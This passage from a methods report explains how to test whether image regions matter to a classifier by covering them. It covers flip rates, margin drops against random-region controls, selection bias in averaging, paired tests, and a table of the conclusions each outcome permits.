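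McNemar's test in this form needs one random region per photograph. With 20, the researcher can score each photograph 1 if altering the face flipped its class and 0 if not, then subtract the share of random regions that flipped it. Resampling the photographs gives a confidence interval for the average difference.

### The selection trap

Same-class reductions cover only the images that did not flip. When two removals flip different images, their reductions describe different sets of photographs.

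In the invented example, suppose the dog logit fell in every photograph that flipped. Covering the face then produces 130 same-class reductions, or 65% of the 200 photographs, and covering a random region produces 156, or 78%. The random region looks more important on this measure because covering the face flipped 40 more photographs, and flipped photographs are not counted.

Averaging the size of the reduction does not solve the problem. Suppose the margins fell by these average amounts, also invented:

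| Photographs | Number | Margin drop, face covered | Margin drop, random region covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip both times | 15 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Flip only with face covered | 45 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Flip only with random region covered | 5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Never flip | 135 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Averaging the margin drop separately for each removal, using only the photographs that did not flip, gives 1.0 for faces (140 photographs) and 1.1 for random regions (180 photographs). The face average leaves out the 45 photographs whose margins fell most when the face was removed, but the random average includes them, which raises it.

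The result reverses if we compare both removals on the same 135 photographs, those that never flipped. The average logit change is then 1.0 for removing faces and 0.8 for removing random regions. This comparison still leaves out the 45 photographs with the strongest response, so the difference of 0.2 understates the effect.

Averaging over all 200 photographs avoids selection. A margin has a value whether or not the class flips, so no photograph has to be dropped. This average should therefore be the main result. It is 1.825 for faces and 1.215 for random regions, a difference of 0.61. The 135 photographs whose class does not flip can show whether the region matters in those cases too.

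A paired t-test can check the average difference. *CASE* (2025) uses one to compare how much confidence drops when 5% of the pixels are removed from the same images under different explanation methods. Applying the test to margins is this report's inference. If the 200 differences in the example had a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error would be 0.11 and the t statistic about 5.8, again far larger than chance would be likely to produce.

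The seal detector in *On Thin Ice* is a real example, in which a flip means that the detection disappeared. The percentages are consistent with a total of 75 cases, and the last column is calculated from that total.

| Fill | Flip rate | Mean confidence drop, all cases | Mean confidence drop, unflipped cases | Unflipped cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background colour | 97.33% | 0.97 | 0.10 | 2 |
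| Noise | 80.00% | 0.87 | 0.37 | 15 |
| Blur | 21.33% | 0.27 | 0.07 | 59 |

Filling with the background colour caused more flips and a larger overall drop than noise did, but a smaller drop among the unflipped cases. That smaller drop is based on only two detections, because the fill suppressed the other 73.

When comparing networks on shared images, it is safer to select the images before removing anything from them. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) compared four networks on the 140 of 198 images that all of them classified correctly, and the networks' ranking stayed the same. Differences in accuracy therefore don't explain the ranking, although the networks could still have had different starting margins on those images.

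### What each combination permits

For a single image, the researcher can combine the class flip with the margin drop relative to the control. The control should include about 20 random regions, because the tested region would cause a larger drop than a single random region half the time by chance.

A class flip gives no reason to single out the tested region if the average margin drop for random regions was at least as large as the drop for the tested region. The tested region's drop must have reached the starting margin for the class to flip, so at least one random region must also have flipped it.

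The conclusions below are inferences from the condition for a flip and the use of controls. Each applies to the fills the researcher tried.

| Class flip? | Margin falls more than with the control? | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The decision depended on the region. If some random regions also flip the class, the image was easy to flip, and the evidence is weaker. |
| Yes | No | The removal changed the decision, but there is no evidence that this region mattered more than others. A small starting margin or the fill may be responsible. |
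| No | Yes | The region supported the class against its rivals, but the decision survived without it. A large starting margin or similar evidence elsewhere may explain why. |
| No | No | The test found no special role for the region. It does not establish that the region is irrelevant, because another part of the image may provide the same evidence or the fill may have left some of it in place. |
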